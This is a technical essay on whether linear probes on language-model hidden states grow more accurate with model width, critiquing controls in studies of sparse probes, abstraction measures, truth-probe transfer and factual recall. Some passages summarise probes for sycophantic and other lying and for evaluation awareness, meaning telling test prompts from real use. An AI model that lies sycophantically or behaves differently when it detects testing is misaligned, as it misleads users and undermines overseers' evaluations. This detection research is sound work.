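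Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared how well the activations of more than 600 image models predict brain recordings. They randomly projected each layer's activations to 30,000 dimensions, mainly to save computation. Predictions still improved with parameter count before levelling off, though increasing the number of training images helped more. Projecting to 30,000 dimensions typically changes squared distances by under 1 per cent, so it limits the number of regression weights but controls for little else. They left out the projection when comparing models before and after further training, so that it couldn't affect the difference.

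A random subset of coordinates gives similar results if the information is spread evenly across them, but it penalises wide models if the information is concentrated in a few. A subset of 256 has a 25 per cent chance of including any particular coordinate of the narrow model, but only a 6 per cent chance for the wide one. If a single coordinate held the whole concept, the wide model would usually appear not to represent it. Averaging over many subsets makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias. A random projection avoids it by mixing all the coordinates first.

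### Sparse probes across Pythia sizes

A sparse probe uses only the *k* most useful coordinates. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations, and reduced *k* from 256 to 1.

Their probes read the neurons inside each layer instead of the hidden state. These neurons are more likely to have individual meanings, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Each layer has four neurons per coordinate of the hidden state, or 2,048 in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest.

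On average, larger models concentrated each feature in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by type of feature:

- Probes for programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" changed little with size.
- Some of the simplest text features, such as capitalisation, were more concentrated in the smallest models.

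Gurnee and colleagues suggest this happens because larger models learn rarer features that small models lack, and because they split some broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

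Even at a fixed *k*, the larger model has an advantage because it offers more neurons to choose from. If the neurons' usefulness for some feature follows the same bell curve in both models, the best of 2,048 will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 16,384 about 4.0. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on a shortlist of the 1,024 neurons whose average activity differed most between the classes, but in a larger model that shortlist is drawn from more neurons. They also reported results from the best layer, which gives the largest model 32 chances at a high score and the smallest 6.

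Gurnee and colleagues used a fairer baseline at each model size, giving the probe *k* random combinations of all the neurons. In a separate comparison of selection methods, they also tried choosing neurons at random. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged examples that are correct and the share of true examples that the probe flags. Averaged over models and features, probes scored 0.57 with one random neuron and 0.76 with eight. With the best selection methods, they scored 0.83 with one neuron and about 0.90 with eight. Much of a small sparse probe's performance therefore doesn't depend on finding special neurons.

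Some labels need a far larger *k*. Sparse probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, but accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent at the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that those probes detected surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. A comparison of model sizes at *k* = 8 would have missed most of this signal.

Choosing coordinates can also leak information from the test set. Suppose a researcher has 400 hidden states of pure noise, with labels decided by coin tosses. The researcher picks the ten coordinates that best separate the labels across all 400, trains a probe on 320 states and tests it on the other 80. Accuracy should average 50 per cent, but it averages roughly 65 per cent at width 1,024 and 68 per cent at width 4,096, because the test labels influenced the choice of coordinates. If the researcher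 chooses the coordinates from the training data alone, accuracy averages 50 per cent at both widths.

Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so a similar mistake does less damage, but researchers should still fit the components without the test examples. This can require extra unlabelled text. In Qu's experiment, for instance, 385 labelled messages could not have defined 1,024 components.

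### When the labels choose the directions

*The Confidence Manifold* uses partial least squares to compare, at equal dimension, probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Unlike principal component analysis, this method chooses directions that vary with the label. The table shows AUROC for the smallest and largest of the paper's 11 models.

| Dimensions kept | GPT-2, 124M | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
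| 1 | 0.718 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.951 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.943 |
| 32 | 0.621 | 0.939 |
| All (logistic regression) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The larger model leads at every *k*, but the comparison doesn't hold width constant. With two classes, the first direction in partial least squares is the difference between the class averages, which uses every coordinate. Keeping only that direction amounts to training an ordinary difference-of-averages probe at full width. The models also differ in training, since all those below 1 billion parameters are base models and all the others are instruction-tuned.

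The researchers also report a weak link between lower dimension and higher probe AUROC, with a correlation of −0.43 (18 per cent of the variance). If that is a correlation across the 11 models, it isn't statistically significant (*p* is about 0.19). It also appears to concern intrinsic dimension, which was between 8 and 12 at the best layers, and not width, so it provides little evidence about whether extra coordinates help probes.

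### Widening the smaller model

Researchers can also leave the larger model unchanged and add random features to the smaller one. To expand 1,024 coordinates to 4,096, they would compute 3,072 random weighted sums of them, add a random constant to each sum and replace negative results with zero.

If the widened model's probe is as accurate as the larger model's, random processing of what the small model already represents is enough to produce the larger model's higher accuracy. The larger model may still have a better representation, but the probe accuracies are not evidence that it does.

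If the small model's probe doesn't catch up after random features are added, the result is harder to interpret. The small model's coordinates form 523,776 pairs, and 3,072 random features may miss the combinations that would help the probe. The larger model also computes its features over many layers, and even random processing over that many layers could produce more useful features. With few labels, the added features may lower accuracy, so the comparison needs a learning curve and several random draws.

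### Equal width, unequal probes

The most direct control is to compare models of the same width. Gurnee and Tegmark's results include one such pair, Llama-2-7B and Pythia 6.9B, which both have 4,096 coordinates. Probes for space and time did far better on the Llama models than on the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that training data made the difference, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

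Carmichael provides more equal-width pairs. His probes predict whether a model's loss on a token, a measure of how badly it predicted that token, is higher than its confidence would suggest. He scores each probe by the rank correlation between its output and the loss, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the hidden state. Across 14 models, this correction removed an average of 60 per cent of the raw correlation.

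| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.313 |

Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the same width and training data, but the larger model's score is less than half the smaller one's, even though it predicts text better. Early in training, after 256 steps, their scores were similar, at 0.315 and 0.297. The 1.4B model later lost most of the signal even as its predictions improved. Probes with a hidden layer didn't recover it.

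Two other pairs of models differ in width but have the same numbers of layers and attention heads. Pythia 1.4B is twice as wide as Pythia 410M but has the same score. Pythia 6.9B is 60 per cent wider than Pythia 2.8B and scores 0.240 rather than 0.208. That difference is small compared with the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same width, depth and number of heads. For this signal, then, width matters less than other differences between the models.

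Carmichael attributes the loss in Pythia 410M and 1.4B to their shared configuration of 24 layers and 16 heads. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't show which of the two is responsible. The corrected correlation also measures something narrower than ordinary probe accuracy, which might rise with width even where this score doesn't.

His probes also had more training data on wider models, usually 350 tokens per coordinate, or about 180,000 tokens for Pythia 70M and 1.8 million for Pythia 12B. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 coordinates, the score stayed near the detection limit with fewer than 450 tokens per coordinate and reached its normal level only above 600. Using the same number of tokens for every model could therefore have hidden the signal in the wider ones. However, the extra tokens could also cause a rise in the wider models' scores. Training every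 probe at several token counts would show how much of the rise the extra tokens explain.

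## Testing abstraction by transfer across contexts

Even at equal dimension, a probe may do better on a larger model because the model has a separate code for the concept in each context. Held-out accuracy can't rule this out, so researchers test for it with cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score.

### Both measures on the coloured shapes

Cross-condition generalisation for shape is the average accuracy of two probes, one trained on red pictures and tested on blue ones, the other trained on blue and tested on red. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-triangle directions in the red and blue pictures. The first two rows of the table are the codes from the earlier toy case. The other three are cases where the two measures disagree or fall below chance.

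| Code and concept | Parallelism score | Cross-condition generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent code, shape | 1 | 100% |
| Colour-dependent code, shape | 0 | 50% |
| Colour-dependent code, colour | 0.58 | 100% |
| Reversed code, shape | −1 | 0% |
| Shifted code, shape | 1 | 50% |

In the third row, the concept is colour and the contexts are the two shapes. The red-to-blue direction is (0, 0, 1) for circles and (−1, 1, 1) for triangles, and the cosine between them is 0.58. A probe trained on either shape still identifies colour correctly on the other, so transfer can be perfect even when the directions are only roughly parallel.

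The reversed code is the consistent code with the blue circle and the blue triangle swapped, so a probe trained on red pictures gets every blue picture wrong. Accuracy well below chance is a sign that the information is present but the direction has flipped.

The shifted code moves both blue pictures one unit along the shape direction, to (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1). The shape direction is the same for red and blue, but the threshold learned on red is in the wrong place for blue, so the probe classifies both blue pictures as triangles. AUROC would be 1 on the blue pictures because it ignores the threshold. Reporting AUROC next to accuracy shows whether a failed transfer comes from the direction or from the threshold.

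### What width alone predicts

If a model's directions for shape in red objects and in blue objects are unrelated, we can treat one as fixed and the other as a random unit vector in *n* dimensions. When we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the fixed direction, the cosine between the two directions is the random vector's first coordinate. The vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/*n*, and the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Width alone therefore predicts that transfer between colors fails, and more reliably in wider models, while perfect abstraction predicts a cosine of 1 at any width.

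Real hidden states don't use all their dimensions equally. If two directions are random but follow the variance of the hidden states, the standard deviation of their cosine is about 1/√*D*, where *D* is the participation ratio. With *D* at 35, unrelated directions would often have cosines as large as 0.17 in either direction, whatever the model's width. One moderately positive cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions are related, and researchers need an average over many concepts or a null distribution from the same hidden states.

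Yang and colleagues give a formula that turns the cosine into an error rate. The probe uses the red direction, scaled to length 1. Along it, the averages of the two blue classes are ‖*u*(blue)‖α apart, where α is the parallelism score. If the blue scores are normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is halfway between the blue averages, then

transfer error ≈ Φ(−(‖*u*(blue)‖ / 2σ) α)

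The threshold is reset for the new context, so the formula leaves out the problem with the shifted code. The table gives the error at two ratios of separation to noise.

| Parallelism score, α | Transfer error, separation / 2σ = 2 | Transfer error, separation / 2σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.3 | 73% | 88% |

If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe trained and tested on blue has the error shown in the top row for every value of α. Two models with 97.7 per cent accuracy within each context could therefore have transfer errors of 4 and 27 per cent.

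In the table, at α = 0.3, doubling the separation relative to the noise cuts the transfer error from 27 to 12 per cent, although the directions are no better aligned. A larger model can therefore improve at cross-condition generalisation just because it represents everything with less noise, so evidence for abstraction must also include the parallelism score.

Extra width can even raise accuracy within a context while lowering transfer accuracy. Suppose each context's direction has a shared part of length *a* and a context-specific part of length *b*, with both lengths in units of 2σ. The context-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. Accuracy within a context is then Φ(√(*a*² + *b*²)), and transfer accuracy is Φ(*a*² / √(*a*² + *b*²)).

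| Model | *a* | *b* | α | Accuracy within a context | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Larger, with added context-specific cues | 1 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 98% | 69% |
| Larger, with a stronger shared code | 2 | 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% |

Ordinary probe accuracy is 14 points higher in both larger models than in the small one. But the probe on the larger model with context-specific cues transfers worse than the small model's probe, because it relies mostly on cues that are absent from the other context.

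Small samples can hide a consistent code and make a wider model look less abstract than it is. With *m* examples per class in each context, errors in the class averages shrink the measured parallelism score to about *S* / (*S* + 2/*m*) of its true value, where *S* is the signal in the few-shot formula. In the earlier 20-coordinate example, *S* was 0.45, and adding 80 coordinates of pure noise lowered it to 0.09. With five examples per class, perfectly parallel directions would have a measured cosine of about 0.53 in the narrow model and 0.18 in the wide one. With 100 examples, the cosines would be 0.96 and 0.82.

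### How training aligns the directions

Yang and colleagues also worked out what makes α rise or fall during training. They split the average hidden states of the four kinds of picture into an overall mean, a colour part, a shape part that is the same in both colours, and an interaction part that reverses between colours and separates the two XOR groups. If these parts are perpendicular, the formula from the XOR example applies: α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν (*r*² in that example) is the variance of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part. The interaction part has about 5 per cent of the shape part's variance when α is 0.9, and about 54 per cent when α is 0.3.

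The training inputs and targets have their own values of ν, which we can call ν_x and ν_y. For a linear network with one hidden layer, α eventually settles at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Either clean inputs or clean targets are enough for perfect abstraction. During training, α can rise above its final value before settling, and its peak is closer to 1 when the initial weights are smaller. Models could therefore differ in α only because their training stopped at different points.

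For *L* hidden layers, the final layer settles where

arctanh α = [arctanh α_x + *L* arctanh α_y] / (*L* + 1)

Here α_x and α_y are the parallelism scores of the inputs and targets. If these are 0.38 and 0.75, the final score is 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.72 with eight. Depth raises α if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, but width does not appear in the formula.

The derivation assumes linear layers, highly symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal, none of which holds for a language model. Yang and colleagues therefore trained small image networks on coloured cubes and spheres, with 20 runs at each depth. The parallelism score rose as they increased the number of residual blocks from two to eight, with the width fixed at 32. Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, so a clear rise in α with model size wouldn't show that width was responsible.

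### Language directions in Gemma 4

Nonlinear steps weaken abstraction in this theory. Yang and colleagues proved that two common types of nonlinearity can't raise a positive α in very wide networks. They tested the idea on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model from Google, by replacing the nonlinear step in the last layer's feed-forward block with a linear one.

Their concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, like "man" and "hombre". For each language pair, they subtracted one word's hidden state from the other's in every word pair, then averaged the cosine similarity over all 3,160 pairs of these differences. They also trained a logistic regression on 40 of the word pairs to tell the languages apart and tested it on the other 40.

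| Measure, averaged over 18 concepts | Original model | Nonlinear step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between differences | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The cosine rose for all 18 concepts. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 of them and fell for the other, French and Spanish, from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent, which is one word out of 80. The number of coordinates didn't change, so width can't explain the gain. But the gain is less than one word per concept, and new words in the same two languages are only a small change of context.

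A cosine of 0.207 between single pairs is compatible with 94 per cent accuracy because much of each difference is specific to its own word. If those parts are independent, the average of 40 differences has a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction. A cosine between single pairs is therefore not comparable with one between averages of many examples.

Yang and colleagues controlled for dimension more carefully when they applied the parallelism score to recordings from monkeys. They had 168 recording sites in inferior temporal cortex and 88 in V4, an earlier visual area, so they repeatedly drew 88 sites from the larger set. They used animals, fruits, tables and boats to test two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs. Decoders transferred with 66 and 60 per cent accuracy in inferior temporal cortex, but with only 39 and 37 per cent in V4, where the directions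 partly reversed. The gap in parallelism score between the two areas was about 0.68 for both concepts and was essentially the same when they used all 168 sites, so the extra sites had not produced it.

### Reversal learning in 11 language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied both measures to 11 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

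The models played a guessing game in text. On each turn, a model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and chose "left" or "right". The text then showed the correct response and a reward of $25 or $5. The game had two hidden contexts, and each word's correct response in one was the wrong response in the other. The context switched without warning every 15 to 32 turns.

After a switch, the model's first answer is usually wrong. A model that infers the switch from this error can get the other three words right before it has seen them in the new context, whereas a model that learns each word separately will make the same mistake on them. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if the model's first answers to the other words after a switch were significantly better than chance. The share of such sessions rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

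They recorded hidden states just before each new word appeared and again just before the model responded. Context, response and reward combine into eight conditions, which have 35 balanced dichotomies. For each dichotomy they computed three scores:

- **Ordinary decoding** is the held-out accuracy of a linear probe trained on all eight conditions.
- **Cross-condition generalisation** leaves out one condition from each side, trains on the other six and tests on the two left out. The score averages all 16 ways of doing this.
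- **The parallelism score** pairs the four conditions on one side with the four on the other and averages the cosines between the four resulting directions. There are 24 possible pairings, and the score is the highest average among them.

Choosing the best of 24 pairings raises the parallelism score even when the geometry is random, so zero is the wrong baseline. Zeng and Wang built a null distribution by shuffling the coordinates separately for each condition. This preserves the number of coordinates and the values within each condition but removes any direction the conditions share. For ordinary decoding, they shuffled the labels instead.

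The table shows the scores for context just before the response.

| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.468 | 0.549 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But sessions with inference came disproportionately from larger models, and the significance test shuffled sessions without regard to which model produced them. Some of the difference could therefore reflect model size rather than inference. Zeng and Wang's analysis of errors is more persuasive. Within sessions that showed inference, the context geometry was weaker on turns the model got wrong, most clearly in the parallelism score.

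### The trend with size

Zeng and Wang also correlated each score with model size, using one average per model.

| Measure for context | Before the new word | Before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.35 (*p* = 0.30) | Positive and significant |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.35 (*p* = 0.30) | 0.49 (*p* = 0.12) |
| Parallelism score | 0.66 (*p* = 0.03) | 0.40 (*p* = 0.23) |

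Just before the response, context was significantly easier to decode in larger models. The two measures of abstraction also rose with model size, but their increases were not significant. With 11 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a real increase in abstraction. Before the new word appeared, the parallelism score rose significantly with model size (*p* = 0.03), but this result would not remain significant after correcting for the six tests in the table.

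The results for the response (left or right) fit the dimension account better. In larger models, probes decoded the response more accurately, but its directions were less consistent across conditions. The same models can show hints of increasing abstraction for one variable and decreasing abstraction for another, so a single explanation may not cover every concept.

The ordinary decoding scores don't control for dimension. Zeng and Wang joined the hidden states from all the intermediate layers into one vector, which was longer for larger models because they had more layers and wider ones. They optionally reduced this vector by principal component analysis, but they kept enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, so the number of components could still differ between models.

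### Changing the geometry without changing the width

Zeng and Wang then trained the same models further, which changes the geometry while the width stays the same. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions of the game. This training did not include the nonsense words used for evaluation.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
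| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on the first inference turn | 45% | 77% |
| Ordinary decoding of context | 0.750 | 0.869 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.481 | 0.638 |

Ordinary decoding rose by 12 points without any added coordinates. Learning alone can therefore produce a rise of that size, along with more parallel directions, but this doesn't show why larger models have better probes.

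In the other experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make the directions for context, response and reward parallel across conditions, not to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first inference turn rose from 45 to 63 per cent. The gain was 21 points when they constrained the higher layers and 17 when they constrained the middle ones. The 5-point gain from constraining the lower layers was not statistically significant.

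Zeng and Wang concluded that abstract geometry plays a functional role in inference. The experiment supports that view, but the training used the true context and correct response on every turn to sort the hidden states into conditions. The models may have learned something about the game from those labels that was unrelated to parallel directions. A control that used the same labels to make the conditions easier to separate, without making their directions parallel, would help distinguish the effect of the labels from the effect of the geometry.

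### Truth probes across datasets

Researchers have tested transfer more often for probes that detect whether a statement is true than for most other probes. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Sam Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on simple statements about one subject, such as the locations of cities, and tested them on another, such as Spanish translations. Probes trained and tested on the same subject were nearly perfect, so only the transfer results could show whether the models had a general representation of truth.

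Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared some of the published transfer results with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on counts of words and short character strings. Garg tested this classifier on the same new dataset as the probe.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text-only accuracy | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
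| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence of a shared direction, since nothing in the wording of number comparisons helps with Spanish vocabulary. They show little about the effect of model size, because the smaller model's transfer is already close to perfect. In the larger model, transfer is much worse in the third row and better in the last, though there it only improves from almost always wrong to about chance.

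A change of direction could explain the third row. A probe trained on "The city of Calgary is in Canada" might detect whether the city and country match, which is the same as truth for plain statements and the opposite for negated ones. Adding negated statements to the training set breaks the correlation between matching and truth, and the second row shows how well this can work.

Marks and Tegmark later compared more transfers. One of them wrote in a comment on the online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* that truth probes seemed to generalise better in larger models, based on Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is better evidence of a trend than the four transfers in the table because it covers more cases. But the three models differ in depth and knowledge as well as width, and a less noisy representation would improve transfer even if α stayed the same.

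The report tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets that ranged from city locations to film reviews. It scored each probe by dividing its accuracy on a new dataset by the best accuracy achieved by training on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent of the probes scored more than 80 per cent, and the best averaged 92.8 per cent. This measure can make a weak probe look good. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 60 per cent of the time, for example, random guessing scores 83 per cent.

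### Recent tests of truth transfer

Later work has found that transfer depends on the layer, the type of truth and the model's training, all of which can vary while width stays the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, their AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones in nearly every comparison. By the middle layers, these probes transferred well. Based on held-out accuracy alone, all these layers would have seemed to represent truth equally well.

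*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 within every domain. Those trained on any of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) also transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to these types. Probes trained on another form of lying, where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed, had an AUROC of about 0.28.

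An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a similar pattern of successes and failures, so the boundaries between domains remained in a much larger model. Further training had a clearer effect than size. Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models than in the chat models made from them. Chat training doesn't change a model's width, so it can change how consistently the model encodes a concept without changing the number of dimensions.

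A probe may also fail on a new subject because the model has learned little about it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) avoids this problem by training probes on plain statements and testing them on negated statements of the same facts. Failure on this test is more likely to come from how the model represents truth than from facts it hasn't learned.

### When shared wording transfers

Successful transfer doesn't prove abstraction if the two contexts share surface features. Garg re-examined probes that infer a user's age, gender and social class from conversations with a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the conversations and Llama-2-Chat wrote others, each playing users with known attributes. A text-only classifier trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama-2-Chat ones was 88 per cent accurate for age (chance was 25 per cent), 76 per cent for gender (chance was 50) and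 90 per cent for socioeconomic status (chance was 33). A probe on hidden states could therefore match those figures using only surface features of the text.

An untrained network can look abstract for the same reason. It gives the words "circle" and "triangle" random vectors, and the difference between those vectors is nearly the same after "red" as after "blue". The parallelism score for shape could then be close to 1, although the network has learned nothing. A better test uses different words for the concept in each context and also measures transfer in an untrained network.

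Likelihood is another shared feature, since true statements are often more likely to appear in text than false ones. Negated statements can reverse this pattern. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would do badly on these statements, so the 0.99 in Garg's table must come from something else.

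### When the probe is at fault

A probe may also fail to transfer because of how researchers trained it. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight ways of finding a truth direction on the same hidden states. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference between class averages for how examples vary within each class, did better than the plain difference on familiar datasets and worse on new ones. The adjustment gives more weight to low-variance directions. With 400 training questions and 5,120 coordinates, many of these directions may separate the classes only by chance.

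The training data can matter even more. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, including those where single-domain probes had failed. The model therefore had directions that worked across domains, but training a probe on one domain did not favor them over cues specific to that domain. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that joint training improves transfer, though it describes transfer between datasets as still difficult.

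Training a probe jointly on every domain weakens the test, because the probe can combine a separate cue for each domain. With thousands of coordinates and only a handful of domains, it can do this easily. Researchers can instead train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain.

### Transfer and use

A direction can be the same in every context even if no later layer uses it. Its parallelism score would be 1, but removing it would not change the model's output.

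Zeng and Wang's results include a possible case of this. In sessions without inference, ordinary probes decoded the context with an accuracy of 0.895 before the new word appeared, and cross-condition generalisation was 0.884. The models had a context code that carried over to new conditions, yet they failed to apply a switch to the other words. However, the analysis kept only turns with correct answers, and most turns came well after a switch, so the code may have been missing just after one, when it was needed.

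Researchers can test use and abstraction together by measuring a direction in one context and applying it in another. With the coloured shapes, they would add the direction from red circle to red triangle to the hidden state for a blue circle, then ask the model to name the shape. If the model answers "triangle", and random directions of the same length don't have that effect, it uses a shape code that red and blue pictures share. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, as with amnesic probing.

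## Published accuracy-by-size results and the controls they used

Four recent studies tracked linear probes across model sizes. Tamoyan and colleagues used them to predict whether a model would recall a fact. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* describes probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. Li and Kim probed for grammaticality. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed for pairings that the prompt had just introduced. The widths in the table come from the models' public configurations.

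| | Factual recall | Evaluation awareness | Grammaticality | Pairings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 Pythia models, 70M to 12B | 15 models, 0.27B to 70B | 25 models, 14M to 14B | 5 Pythia models, 160M to 6.9B |
| Width | 512 to 5,120 | 640 to 8,192 | 128 to 5,120 | 768 to 4,096 |
| Training labels | About 10,250 | 203 entries | 1,600 sentences | 25 possible answers; number of trials not reported |
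| Probe | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
| Test data | 30% of the same dataset | 400 prompts from another dataset | 67 datasets from another benchmark | Separate trials of the same task |
| Layer | Not stated; probably an average | Best layer on the test prompts | Final layer | Middle layer |
| Result as size grows | AUROC of 0.55, then 0.84 to 0.86 | Best AUROC moves further from 0.5 | Success on 13.4% to 94.0% of datasets | Near the baseline, then 0.65 to 0.71 |
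| Main controls | Untrained network at one size | Change of dataset | Shuffled labels, change of dataset, sentence probability | Guessing among the answers in the prompt, training checkpoints |
| What the design can exclude | A steady benefit from width above 1.4B | Memorised training examples | Memorised examples, choice of best layer | Width as a sufficient cause, choice of best layer |

### Factual recall

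In the earlier Pythia results, AUROC barely changes above 1.4 billion parameters, although width grows 2.5 times. The gain over the baseline keeps rising, but the changing balance of labels is only one of its weaknesses.

The training and test prompts may also overlap in subject. The dataset has about four prompts for each film, footballer, city or song. If Tamoyan and colleagues split the prompts at random, about 97 per cent of test prompts would concern something that also appeared in training, because the other three prompts about the same subject would all land in the test set only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³).

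For Gemma 2 2B, 1,804 of the 3,669 entities had the same label on every prompt, so a probe that memorised one label per entity would often be right on new prompts. Extra width makes this kind of memorising easier, as in the example with 600 words and one coin toss for each. Similar accuracy on training and test prompts doesn't rule out memorising, because memorised entities raise both.

The probe on Pythia 12B had 5,121 weights and about 10,254 training prompts, almost exactly two per weight. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier of that size can fit nearly half of all possible labellings of that many points in general position. The probe trained for only three epochs and reached 80 per cent accuracy, so it used little of that capacity.

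Entity type is an even simpler clue. According to the paper's counts, Pythia 12B had "forgotten" 84 per cent of the facts about players and songs, 63 per cent of those about cities and 33 per cent of those about films. A rule based only on entity type would be right 76 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 79 per cent and 0.85 for the probe. The film counts are identical to those for Gemma 2 2B, which looks like a copying error. Adjusting them to match the overall balance reported elsewhere in the paper lowers the rule's scores to about 70 per cent and 0.71, still well above guessing.

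A prompt's type can become a better clue to its label as the model learns more facts. When a model recalls almost nothing, nearly every prompt gets the same label regardless of type, but when it recalls many film facts and few song facts, type helps predict the label. The gain over the baseline could therefore rise because larger models recall more about some subjects than others.

The results for the two Gemma models are another reason to distrust that gain. It fell from 0.311 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.265 in Gemma 2 9B, while AUROC rose slightly from 0.896 to 0.903. The 2B model also had a higher AUROC than Pythia 12B, although it is less than half as wide (2,304 coordinates against 5,120). The labels depend on the model, however, so the probes were not solving quite the same task.

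The untrained control covers only Pythia 1.4B. At step 0, the model's probe accuracy matched the baseline, but that doesn't prove the probe detected no signal. Accuracy also matched the baseline on the trained 70M model, even though the AUROC was 0.551, slightly above the chance level of 0.5. If the researchers took the labels from each checkpoint's own predictions, the probe's task also changed during training.

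Tamoyan and colleagues tested their probe in altered contexts, but only on Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79 per cent when they put an unrelated sentence before the prompt, and to 65 per cent when they used other facts about the same entity instead. These tests would need to be repeated at several model sizes to show whether larger models have a more consistent code.

### Evaluation awareness and the best layer

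The evaluation-awareness probes are less prone to overfitting. The researchers built each probe from 203 entries, including questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and tested it on 400 prompts from a different dataset, scoring each prompt by its average position along the probe's direction. A difference-of-averages probe has little ability to use extra dimensions to fit its training entries, and memorising those entries would help little on the new prompts.

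They did, however, use the test prompts to choose the best layer. The dataset has 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts. If a probe ranks them at random, its AUROC has a standard error of

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 × 200 × 200)) = 0.029

The researchers scored each layer by the absolute distance of its AUROC from 0.5 and kept the largest. The table gives estimates of what that largest distance would be, on average, if every layer performed at chance. The last column assumes that neighbouring layers are so similar that eight of them count as only one independent score.

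| Model | Layers | Distance from 0.5, independent layers | Distance from 0.5, one independent chance per eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
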